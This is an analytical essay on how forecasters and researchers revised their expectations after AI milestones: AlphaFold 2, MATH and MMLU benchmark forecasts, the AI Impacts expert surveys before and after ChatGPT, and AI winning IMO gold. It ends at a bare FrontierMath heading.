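Experts in structure prediction accepted AlphaFold 2's accuracy almost at once. The assessors had seen its predictions by August 2020, and the public learned the scores on 30 November. AlQuraishi judged that most people at that week's conference came to agree with the organisers that the problem was solved for single protein chains. They agreed before they knew how the program worked, since DeepMind's talk gave few details and the full paper and code came out only in 2021. Reactions were more mixed in fields further from structure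 prediction. In the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, conducted after AlphaFold 2, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had hardly changed.

The word "solved" caused more argument. "In some sense, the problem is solved," Moult said in late 2020, quoted in Nature's *After AlphaFold* (2022). The CASP organisers' press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), called the problem "largely solved for single proteins". IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*, in a crystallographers' newsletter, agreed there had been a dramatic advance and asked, "but what, exactly?"

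One objection was that AlphaFold 2 relies on related sequences, which a real protein doesn't need in order to fold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied in 2021 that the program's accuracy on the hardest CASP targets no longer fell when there were fewer related sequences, although DeepMind found some loss below about 30 sequences in larger tests. Another objection was that AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape but doesn't explain how the chain gets there. AlQuraishi agreed that the folding process was a separate scientific problem, which might take five years or a hundred to solve.

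Many proteins work only as part of a complex of several proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 could predict the structures of single chains, but there was little progress on complexes. AlQuraishi predicted that complexes would be easier than single chains had been, because the main idea was now in place. He was largely right. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* gives a success rate for complexes of 90% in the 2022 round, up from 31% in 2020, mainly because entrants had built a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes into their own systems.

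DeepMind did not enter the 2022 round. On Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), 127 forecasters had put the chance of a win for DeepMind's parent company at 90%. An essay on Metaculus put it at only 40%, mainly because of doubts that DeepMind would enter. The crowd correctly expected DeepMind's technology to dominate, but was wrong to expect the company to take part.

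By 2024, predictions for single proteins had stopped improving, probably because they were already about as close to the experimental structures as experimental error allows. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that predictions for complexes had not reached that limit, especially for complexes involving antibodies, where the antibody and its target share no evolutionary history that a program could use. Results were generally poor for proteins with several alternative shapes, although there were few test cases. Such proteins are a major area of planned expansion for CASP's seventeenth round, in 2026. Moult's verdict has held up well for the problem he was judging, and the critics were right that it left out much of what biologists want to know.

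### When biologists began to rely on the predictions

Just after AlphaFold 2's 2020 contest result, AlQuraishi asked his Twitter followers how excited biologists were by its accuracy. About 80% of respondents were pretty or very excited, and about 10% were unimpressed. He called the poll very unscientific. It also measured enthusiasm rather than use, and planning an experiment around a predicted structure takes more trust than admiring a contest score. He thought biologists in general might take more than a few years to accept the predictions, and only after a long run of experiments had agreed with them.

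Some experimenters relied on the predicted structures immediately. X-ray data alone are often not enough to work out a structure, and a good prediction can supply what is missing. Researchers solved three difficult CASP structures this way in 2020. AlphaFold 2 also estimates its error for each part of a protein. These estimates proved accurate, so biologists could tell which parts of a prediction to distrust. In 2021 DeepMind released the code and opened a database of predicted structures with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for nearly all catalogued proteins.

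By the 2024 round of CASP, the large majority of entrants used some version of AlphaFold in their methods. But CASP entrants are prediction specialists, and no survey asked ordinary biologists the same question before and after 2020, so it is unknown how long they took to change their views. In October 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, almost four years after the result that had convinced the specialists within days. A prize committee has reasons to wait that a working biologist does not, so the award gives, at best, the latest date by which the wider profession had accepted the result.

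Biologists still do experiments even though they rely on predicted structures. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, a feature from the science magazine *Quanta* reposted by Fudan University, describes a tool that changed how biologists work without replacing laboratory work. For the 2024 round, 56 experimental groups supplied 101 newly studied targets, and in a few cases the computed models helped them find small errors in their structures.

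## Language-model benchmarks: what forecasters expected from 2021 to 2025

From 2021, several groups made numerical forecasts of how language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) would score on the same two benchmarks. AlphaFold 2 had no such forecasts. Some groups forecast again after seeing the results, so it is possible to check whether the first surprise made the second one smaller.

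### Two hard tests

The MATH benchmark consists of problems from competitions for strong high-school students. A program has to produce each answer rather than choose from a list. An invented example in the same style is: how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? (The answer is 400.) According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, the best model scored about 7% when MATH came out in early 2021, while computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. The benchmark's creators found that larger models did only slightly better, and wrote that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

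MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. A question might describe a patient with low blood pressure, low sodium and high potassium, and ask which glands are probably failing (the adrenals). Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020. The benchmark's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

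### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best published score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of recognising images altered to fool the program. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 participants.

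At the time, the forecasters had no good reason to suspect that AI forecasts generally underestimated the pace of progress. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, cited by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasts overestimated it.

The Hypermind forecasters predicted that the best models would score 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. Both were above the forecasters' 90% ranges, which means the forecasters had given scores that high a probability of less than about 5%. Their forecast for the video benchmark was close, at 73.0% against a result of 75.3%. They were too optimistic about the altered-image benchmark, predicting 70.4% when the best program scored 66.6%.

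If 90% ranges are accurate and the results are independent, there is only about a 5% chance that two or more of four results fall outside them. But these results weren't independent. Better language models raised the scores on both MATH and MMLU, so it is fairer to count one large miss than two.

The low pay and the platform may have contributed. Hypermind limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which could have made some of them look overconfident. But Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, faced no such limit when Steinhardt paid it about $2,500 for a forecast. It gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

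The model that reached 50.3% was Google's Minerva. Google had trained it on a large amount of mathematical text, and it wrote out its reasoning before answering. It also attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer. MATH's creators were right that larger models alone would not be enough, but better methods arrived in only about a year and a half.

Google published the score on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts were for. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The error in years depends much less on the closing date. In 2021 the forecasters' median for June 2025 was 52%, and models passed that level between June 2022 and June 2023, so the milestone error was two to three years.

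Hypermind's participants were not AI researchers, and nobody has found registered forecasts from researchers for the same date. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that reaching 52% on MATH by 2025 would be faster progress than he expected, and his impression was that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. At least one person told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. This suggests that researchers would have done worse than the professional forecasters, but the evidence is only anecdotal.

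### Was the second error smaller?

In 2021, Hypermind's median forecast for the MATH score in June 2023 was 21%. About three weeks after Google published Minerva's score, the median forecast was 64.1%. The actual score was 69.6%, so the forecasters had corrected almost nine-tenths of their original error within those weeks.

| Benchmark and date | Record when they forecast | Hypermind median | Actual score | Error in points |
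|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 7% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 |
| MATH, June 2023 | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 5.5 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 |

Most of that change required no judgement. The questions were about the best score so far, which can't fall, so anyone who had heard of Minerva had to raise their forecast to at least 50.3%. A better test is how much further progress forecasters expected over the next year. They expected about 14 more points on MATH and 5 on MMLU, and models gained 19 on each.

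The MMLU forecast was too low even given the results already public. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva scored about 20 points higher on the 19 of 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics. A single model with the strengths of both would have scored about 74%, more than forecasters predicted for the following June. Steinhardt pointed this out in July 2022, while the contest was still open. One participant later wondered whether some of the entries were left over from 2021, in which case part of the error came from people who had not revised their forecasts.

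Other forecasters did better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranked the Metaculus crowd first, slightly ahead of himself. The Metaculus median for MATH had been 74%. Steinhardt and his research group had made his forecast in an hour. They calculated that MATH scores had been rising by 2.9 points a month, which would have taken the record from 50.3% to 85.1% by June 2023. Scores on other benchmarks had usually risen more slowly after an early jump, so they tried 60% of that speed, which gave 71%. They also listed possible improvements, and most of those listed for MATH happened, although Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data.

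These successes were not independent, because Steinhardt adjusted his forecast toward the Metaculus median. The result also depended on the rules. The 69.6% came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the same research paper included a score about ten points higher. Steinhardt, who was also the judge, excluded the higher score because it relied on training data that the rules did not allow. If he had counted it, everyone's MATH forecast would have been too low again.

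In later years, forecast errors in percentage points had to shrink because scores were approaching 100%. In July 2022 the Metaculus median for MATH in June 2025 was 88%. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, six months before the forecast's target date. The forecast was about seven points too low, and the best model was making fewer than half the mistakes forecasters had expected. The crowd's last median on Barnett's question was 95%, and on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* it was 86.6%, against a result of 86.4%. These final medians are weak evidence of foresight, since people could keep revising their forecasts after most of the scores were public.

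### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants in the XPT forecast the same benchmarks for 2024 and 2030. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and about half of the participants were superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then joined mixed groups. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

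Minerva's score came out close to the deadline for the first forecasts, which most people submitted around July. In those forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. They had evidently missed Minerva, though Steinhardt notes that some may have run out of time. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because the experts had heard about Minerva.

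When participants made their final forecasts, around October, Minerva's score had been public for three months. At least one participant quoted it to the others, along with Hypermind's failure to predict it, and called it "a warning to not underestimate future progress". GPT-4's score was not yet public, but one person who took part in both contests had learned it many months early and so left the MMLU question blank.

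In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the results. It gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts' forecasts were reasonable. Outcomes with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, and three such results in the same direction are only mild evidence of bias, particularly when the same few models produced them. The superforecasters did clearly worse, giving the outcome on each benchmark at most half the probability the experts did. If the three results were independent, multiplying the probability ratios would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. The results were not independent, so the true figure is much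 lower. A fourth AI question, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, surprised both groups even more.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The claim about superforecasters is well supported, but the claim about researchers is less certain. The researchers' first-year forecasts consisted largely of Steinhardt's own remarks and hallway conversations, while the XPT experts were different people who gave numerical forecasts for money. Steinhardt suspects that the extra effort explains part of the difference, and that researchers who agree to make formal forecasts may be better at forecasting than other researchers.

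Months of debate didn't always make the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts more accurate. The experts' estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030 began well above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' estimate rose only a little. Both ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. As with AlphaGo, forecasters had to predict how much a company would spend in order to predict the score it would get.

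### Why "no change" was hard to beat

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Besides AI, these covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, where both superforecasters and experts had expected too much progress. Across all 38, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

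Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about long-term risks. The experts' better results on AI benchmarks are therefore only a weak reason to prefer their forecast about AGI. They gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while the superforecasters gave 1%.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

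The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned either unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A simple rule can score well on such questions without any insight. Suppose a contest has 20 questions about independent events, each with a true probability of 3%. There is a 54% chance that none of them happens. In that case, a rule that assigns 0% to every event gets a perfect Brier score, while a forecaster who correctly says 3% receives a small penalty on each question. If one of the events did occur, the rule would receive the largest possible penalty on that question.

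Unlike many other quantities, a record score on an AI benchmark can't fall, so a forecast of no change is the lowest possible forecast and will be either exactly right or too low. In October 2022, that forecast would have been 50.3% on MATH, 19 points below the record in June 2023 and more than 44 points below the record at the end of 2024.

Extrapolating the trend works better on these benchmarks, but the result depends heavily on the start and end dates used. In early June 2022, the MATH record had hardly moved since the benchmark's release, so extrapolation would have given about 7% for the end of the month. A month later, extrapolating the average gain since release would have given 85.1% after a year and more than 100%, an impossible score, by the end of 2023. Steinhardt's group came close to the right answer by assuming that progress would slow to 60% of its earlier speed, a figure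 they had to choose by judgement.

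## ChatGPT and the surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers between 12 June and 3 August 2022, before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November that year. It put nearly the same questions to a larger sample between 5 and 24 October 2023. These two rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) show what researchers expected before and after language models reached the general public. People who had forecast benchmark scores learned within a year or two how wrong they had been, but the researchers' main forecasts could not be corrected by test scores because they were about machines that can do everything people do.

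### What changed between 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts assigns its questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers), and 774 forecast full automation of labour (FAOL, which concerns occupations instead of tasks). The survey also randomly assigned each person one of two wordings, fixed probabilities or fixed years. Each respondent also made forecasts for four of 39 narrower tasks, so each task received about 250 answers. As before, Grace and colleagues combined the answers by averaging the fitted curves.

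| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. A one-year difference between surveys therefore means very little.

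The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI date only 13, but the expected waits shrank by almost the same proportion, 35% for FAOL and 37% for HLMI. The expected wait for a 10% chance of HLMI also fell, from seven years to four. Different people answered the FAOL and HLMI questions, so the similar changes suggest that researchers had revised their view of the general pace of AI, and that the HLMI result was not peculiar to one question.

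Chance is an unlikely explanation for either change. Grace and colleagues tested the answers of respondents who had named years. If opinion had stayed the same, differences as large as the ones they found would turn up in about one comparison in 10,000 for HLMI and one in 200 for FAOL. Question wording doesn't explain the change either. In 2023, even the fixed-years wording, which always produces later dates, put HLMI sooner than the 2022 forecast for both wordings combined.

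Forecasts for the narrower tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of them in both years, and the dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. But most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, and more than a year had passed between the surveys. If researchers in 2022 expected a task in 2030 and researchers in 2023 expected it in 2029, the wait fell from eight years to six, or by a quarter. That is a smaller cut than for HLMI, but not very different.

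It is impossible to say how much of this was due to ChatGPT. Before the October 2023 survey, OpenAI had also released the stronger model GPT-4, Google and Microsoft had launched their own chatbots, and the AI company Anthropic had released two versions of Claude. Two widely publicised open letters had warned about the dangers of AI. There was no comparison group of researchers who were unaware of these events.

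How long researchers took to revise their forecasts is also uncertain. If the 13-year change was most of what ChatGPT would eventually cause, they took at most eleven months and could have taken only a week, because nobody asked them the same questions between ChatGPT's release and October 2023. If the forecasts were going to move much further, the October 2023 answers may have been only the beginning of the response.

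Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the new date, 2047, reflects learning or just the habit of placing general AI 15 to 25 years ahead. It is 24 years ahead, so it falls within that range. But researchers following this habit in 2016 would have given a date between 2031 and 2041, and they gave 2061. The habit might help explain the new forecast, but it can't explain why the earlier ones were so much later.

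Researchers did not revise all their views. The share who said progress in their own area had sped up during their time in it was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, so it rose only slightly after ChatGPT's release. Expectations about what would follow HLMI hardly changed. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

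### Six years in which the date moved by one

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures and language models began to write fluent text, yet the forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year. Researchers may still have changed their minds. An expert whose date slips a year for every year without HLMI would have given a date six years later in 2022 than in 2016.

Suppose the 2016 forecast came from someone who thought HLMI had the same chance of arriving in every year, if it had not arrived already. A 50% chance within 45 years then requires a yearly chance p for which

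(1 − p)⁴⁵ = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 1.5%. If six years pass without HLMI and without any other news, the yearly chance is still 1.5% and the median wait is still 45 years. The forecast in 2022 should then have been 2067. It was actually 2060, seven years earlier, which corresponds to a yearly chance of about 1.8%. AI Impacts noticed this at the time. Its preliminary report, *2022 ai expert survey results*, compared waits as well as dates and put the reduction at about eight years, using the original figure of 2059.

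The size of the hidden change depends on how the forecaster spread the probability over time. The table below shows what forecasts with the same median, 2061, but different distributions should have become after six years without HLMI or other news.

| Forecaster's belief in 2016 | Expected forecast in 2022 | How much earlier 2060 is |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI will certainly arrive in 2061 | 2061 | 1 year |
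| Arrival is equally likely at any time from 2016 to 2106 | 2064 | 4 years |
| The yearly chance stays constant until HLMI arrives | 2067 | 7 years |
| The yearly chance falls the longer HLMI fails to arrive | 2073 | 13 years |

The last row represents somebody who treats each year without HLMI as a sign that the problem is harder than it looked. For this person, the chance that HLMI has still not arrived after t years is 45/(45 + t). That chance is 45/51 after six years and falls to half that, 45/102, after 57 years, in 2073.

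The 10% dates give some idea of which row is closest to the real forecasts. In 2022 the pooled forecast reached 10% after seven years and 50% after 38. With the same median, it would have reached 10% after 5.8 years if the yearly chance were constant, 7.6 years if arrival were equally likely at any time over 76 years, and 4.2 years if the yearly chance were falling. The 2022 and 2023 forecasts both lie between the constant chance and the equal spread. If the 2016 forecast had a similar shape, the HLMI date in 2022 was four to seven years earlier than it would have been without news.

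That would be a modest revision, and other answers from the same surveys cast doubt on it. The wait for FAOL grew from 120 years to 142. With a constant yearly chance, the date should have moved from 2136 to 2142, but it moved to 2164. The same reasoning that makes respondents look more optimistic about HLMI implies that they had become considerably more pessimistic about FAOL, which is nearly the same thing. They also gave later dates than in 2016 for automating the work of surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers, and an earlier date only for AI researchers.

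Results from the middle of the period are inconclusive. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences. The organisers also recontacted people who had answered in 2016. The 2019 researchers expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 researchers had. But when Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 forecasts for 18 tasks with those from later ESPAI rounds, 15 had moved later and only three earlier.

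That last result is partly automatic, because a pooled date can never be in the past. If researchers in 2016 expected a task by 2021, a new forecast made in 2022 has to be later, whether AI has failed at the task or has already done it. Still, there is no consistent sign that researchers became more optimistic between 2016 and 2022. From 2022 to 2023, both main dates moved earlier, as did the dates for all four occupations and about two-thirds of the tasks. Assuming the chance of HLMI is the same every year, the yearly chance implied by the forecasts rose by less than a fifth in the first six years and by more than half in the next fifteen months.

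### Essays and computer programs

Only ESPAI's forecasts for narrower tasks can be checked against events so far. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the pooled forecast was that AI would be able to write simple Python programs in about eight years (2024) and a history essay that would earn a good high school grade in almost ten (2026). In August 2021, OpenAI released Codex, a model that turned plain-language descriptions into short Python programs. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, wrote school essays on request. If those two releases are taken as the dates of achievement, both forecasts were about three years too late.

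Both dates are debatable. Under ESPAI's definition of a feasible task, a public release may come up to a year after the milestone, which would raise both errors to about four years. By a strict standard, the essay milestone might instead have come later, because the essay also has to get past plagiarism detectors and the first version of ChatGPT sometimes invented facts and sources. Dating it to GPT-4, in March 2023, would reduce the error by only a few months.

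It is harder to say when AI met the programming milestone. Respondents were supposed to imagine a system that received only a specification and some examples of what the program should do, such as lists before and after sorting. The point of the task was to work out an answer, but Codex had been trained on a vast number of sorting programs and was arguably recalling one. If so, Codex didn't meet the milestone in 2021, and it is unclear what evidence would show that a later model had.

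The same forecasters did better on poker. In 2016 they expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker by about the start of 2020, and in July 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player games. They were too early on folding laundry, which they expected by about 2022. Judging the 2016 respondents only on their forecasts for essays and Python would therefore make them look worse than they were. A fair score would need an agreed date for each of the 32 tasks.

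The 2022 forecasts for the two language tasks are harder to defend. Respondents placed both tasks some years ahead, although Codex had been available for almost a year when the survey opened and ChatGPT appeared four months after it closed. ESPAI defines a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year. ChatGPT shows that a laboratory could have built an essay writer within a year of that summer, so the essay task was already feasible. Respondents therefore mostly misjudged what AI could do in 2022, rather than how fast it would improve.

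Ignorance of the latest language models was probably not the main problem. Many respondents may not have tried them, since many who had published at machine-learning conferences worked on other things. But few can have been unaware of ChatGPT by October 2023, so if ignorance had been the main problem, the predicted dates for tasks that chatbots could do should have dropped almost to the present.

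The average change was one year, so there could have been a few such drops, but not many. The standard deviation was two years, so few tasks can have moved by much more than five. Part of the error is probably also because respondents read the tasks strictly, or because the form gave them no way to mark a task as already done.

Newer tasks on the list should cause fewer disputes because it is easier to check whether AI has done them, as with a website that has to take payments. Respondents in 2023 gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a complete payment-processing website from scratch, and a similar chance that it would be able to download a language model and train it further without help. They expected tasks close to their own work to take longer, estimating twelve years until AI could replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper and nineteen until it could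 research and write one.

### Did the profession change its mind, or did different people answer?

ESPAI draws a new sample each time, so a change in the forecast could come from a change in the respondents. In 2023, AI Impacts added four publication venues to the ones it recruited from, but this can't have shifted the forecast by 13 years, because researchers from the new venues held much the same opinions as the other respondents.

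That comparison doesn't account for turnover within the two original conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Some of their 2023 authors had entered the field because of language models, and some of the previous year's authors had not published there again. A single year of turnover seems unlikely to have cut the expected wait by more than a third, but AI Impacts did not follow individuals from one round to the next, so nobody can separate the effect of turnover from that of researchers changing their minds.

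Other critics worry about the people who don't reply. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) was sceptical of any survey with a 15% response rate, and suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had not opened this one. AI Impacts replied in 2025 that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the final page. It also cited an analysis of 199 surveys, which put the expected response rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people at around 10%.

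These are good answers to the suspicion that worried researchers had inflated the survey's estimates of danger, but they are less informative about the dates. AI Impacts found that people who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and that they expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. A perfectly representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date than 2047.

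The bias affects a comparison between two years mainly if it changed between them. If impatient optimists were equally overrepresented in 2022 and 2023, both dates would be too early, but the difference between them would be about right. ChatGPT may have made enthusiasts more willing to answer questions about the future of AI. The vague invitation and the $50 payment make this less likely but don't rule it out.

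### Which date should anyone believe?

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to quote a date. In 2023 the two forecasts were 69 years apart, although the events ought to be nearly the same. Besides the effect of thinking about particular jobs first, Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The survey told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, despite being told otherwise, or they may have thought more about physical work when the question was about occupations.

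The FAOL group also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named occupations in computing and mathematics (91 mentions), followed by the sciences (77), health care (56), and then management and the arts. AI researchers thus most often named work resembling their own, which may have made complete automation seem very remote.

Some evidence favours the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the progress needed for human-level performance their area of AI had made since they joined it, then extrapolated from the answers by assuming a constant rate. The median result was 19 years, much nearer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But a projection for one area, such as speech recognition, need not hold for everything else people do.

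*AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, points out that the definition of HLMI is very demanding because it covers every task, not only intellectual ones. Respondents may not have applied it so literally. They put HLMI 24 years away but the solution of a famous unsolved mathematical problem 27 years away. The two forecasts can be reconciled, since machines could surpass mathematicians without solving a problem that mathematicians haven't solved either. Even so, people who took "every task" seriously would probably have placed HLMI somewhat later than the hardest items on the list.

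Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers, recommends giving a range instead of a single year. He combines the questions on tasks and occupations, and summarises the experts' view as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual headline figure is a 50% chance, rather than 20%, by about 2048.

Including FAOL accounts for only part of the difference. The original analysis gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037, so a simple average of the two for 2048 would be at least 30%. The rest must come from how he fitted and pooled the answers. For example, a few respondents with very early dates raise an average of probabilities much more than they raise a median.

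In December 2024, AI Impacts presented the reanalysis on its own blog, with new charts and code that anyone could use. The criticism is a strong objection to the claim that "experts expect human-level AI in 2047". It is a weaker objection to the finding that experts had brought their forecasts forward, because the original analysis treated the 2022 and 2023 answers in the same way, and the answers to both main questions shifted by about the same proportion. Another method of pooling the answers might change the size of the shift, but only an unusual one would eliminate it.

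### The survey that took 21 months to publish

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). This time 1,580 people took part. In a forum post titled *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), AlexChalk asked for surveys newer than the 2023 one. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied at the end of July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". Three months later the organisation still described them as coming soon. The report seems to have appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

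By comparison, the paper on the 2016 survey came out after about a year, and the preprint on the 2023 survey after less than three months. AI Impacts gave its 2024 report the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that at least some forecast dates had moved earlier again. Until it was published, the latest available ESPAI forecasts were from October 2023, and by September 2026 they were almost three years old.

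The delay also made one of the researchers' forecasts look worse by the time it was published. The 2024 respondents did not expect AI to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics until about 2054, but according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in the same month the report came out.

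## Mathematics: from Olympiad gold to famous open problems

Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the leading school mathematics contest, solved almost all of a benchmark of much harder problems, and settled two famous problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. Forecasters had made predictions about each kind of achievement, and some made their later predictions after seeing the earlier results. If forecasters learn from surprises, the solutions to the famous problems should have surprised them less than the gold-medal result did.

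### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best high-school students six problems over two days. A gold medal usually takes five correct solutions, though in some years four are enough. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how likely an AI was to win gold by 2025. Christiano first said 4%. He then looked through ten recent contests, imagining a very impressive theorem-proving program, and thought gold was unlikely in four, difficult but possible in four, and easier to imagine in two. He raised his estimate to 8%. Yudkowsky, who had not studied the problems, said at least 16%. He had heard that forecasters on Metaculus were at about 8%, which seemed much too low to him, so he doubled it.

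In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) calculated how much the result should change an observer's relative trust in him and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so a gold medal would double the weight of Yudkowsky's opinion relative to Christiano's. If there was no gold, Christiano's opinion would gain only about a tenth in relative weight, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so it would also be reasonable not to change one's trust much.

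Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his own forecasts. It would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, where "transformative" means changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He gave gold an 8% chance, so to be consistent he had to lower his probability to about 23.7% if there was no gold (0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%). Very few forecasters write this down in advance, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they changed their minds enough.

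Nobody surveyed AI researchers about the bet. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%, while Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him. The nearest thing to a survey is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament's domain experts gave Olympiad gold by 2025 an 8.6% chance, and its superforecasters gave it 2.3%.

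The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) moved from 2039 in November 2021 to July 2026 by October 2024, well before AI won gold medals in July 2025. Part of the reason was probably DeepMind's AlphaProof, a specialised system that solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad. The question requires the winning program to be open-source, a condition that one participant in the 2021 debate suspected most forecasters had missed. Those medals therefore didn't settle it, and in August 2025 the median was still a year away.

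Traders on Manifold could bet on gold without that condition. The price on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* moved oddly at first, and one early trader bet it down from 58% to 40%, still far above Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts. In June 2025, the prices listed beside Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* implied a 45% chance of gold at that summer's contest and 58% by the end of the year. Epoch AI, an AI research group, pointed out in its preview *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that the best general-purpose language models could solve only two of six problems on a similar American contest.

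OpenAI announced a gold-level score in July 2025, as did Google DeepMind. The Manifold price jumped to 93%. It didn't go higher because traders weren't sure the announcement met the terms of the bet, though Christiano later confirmed that it did. The result was a big surprise to people who had made their forecasts in 2022, but not to people who were still forecasting a month before the contest.

### FrontierMath

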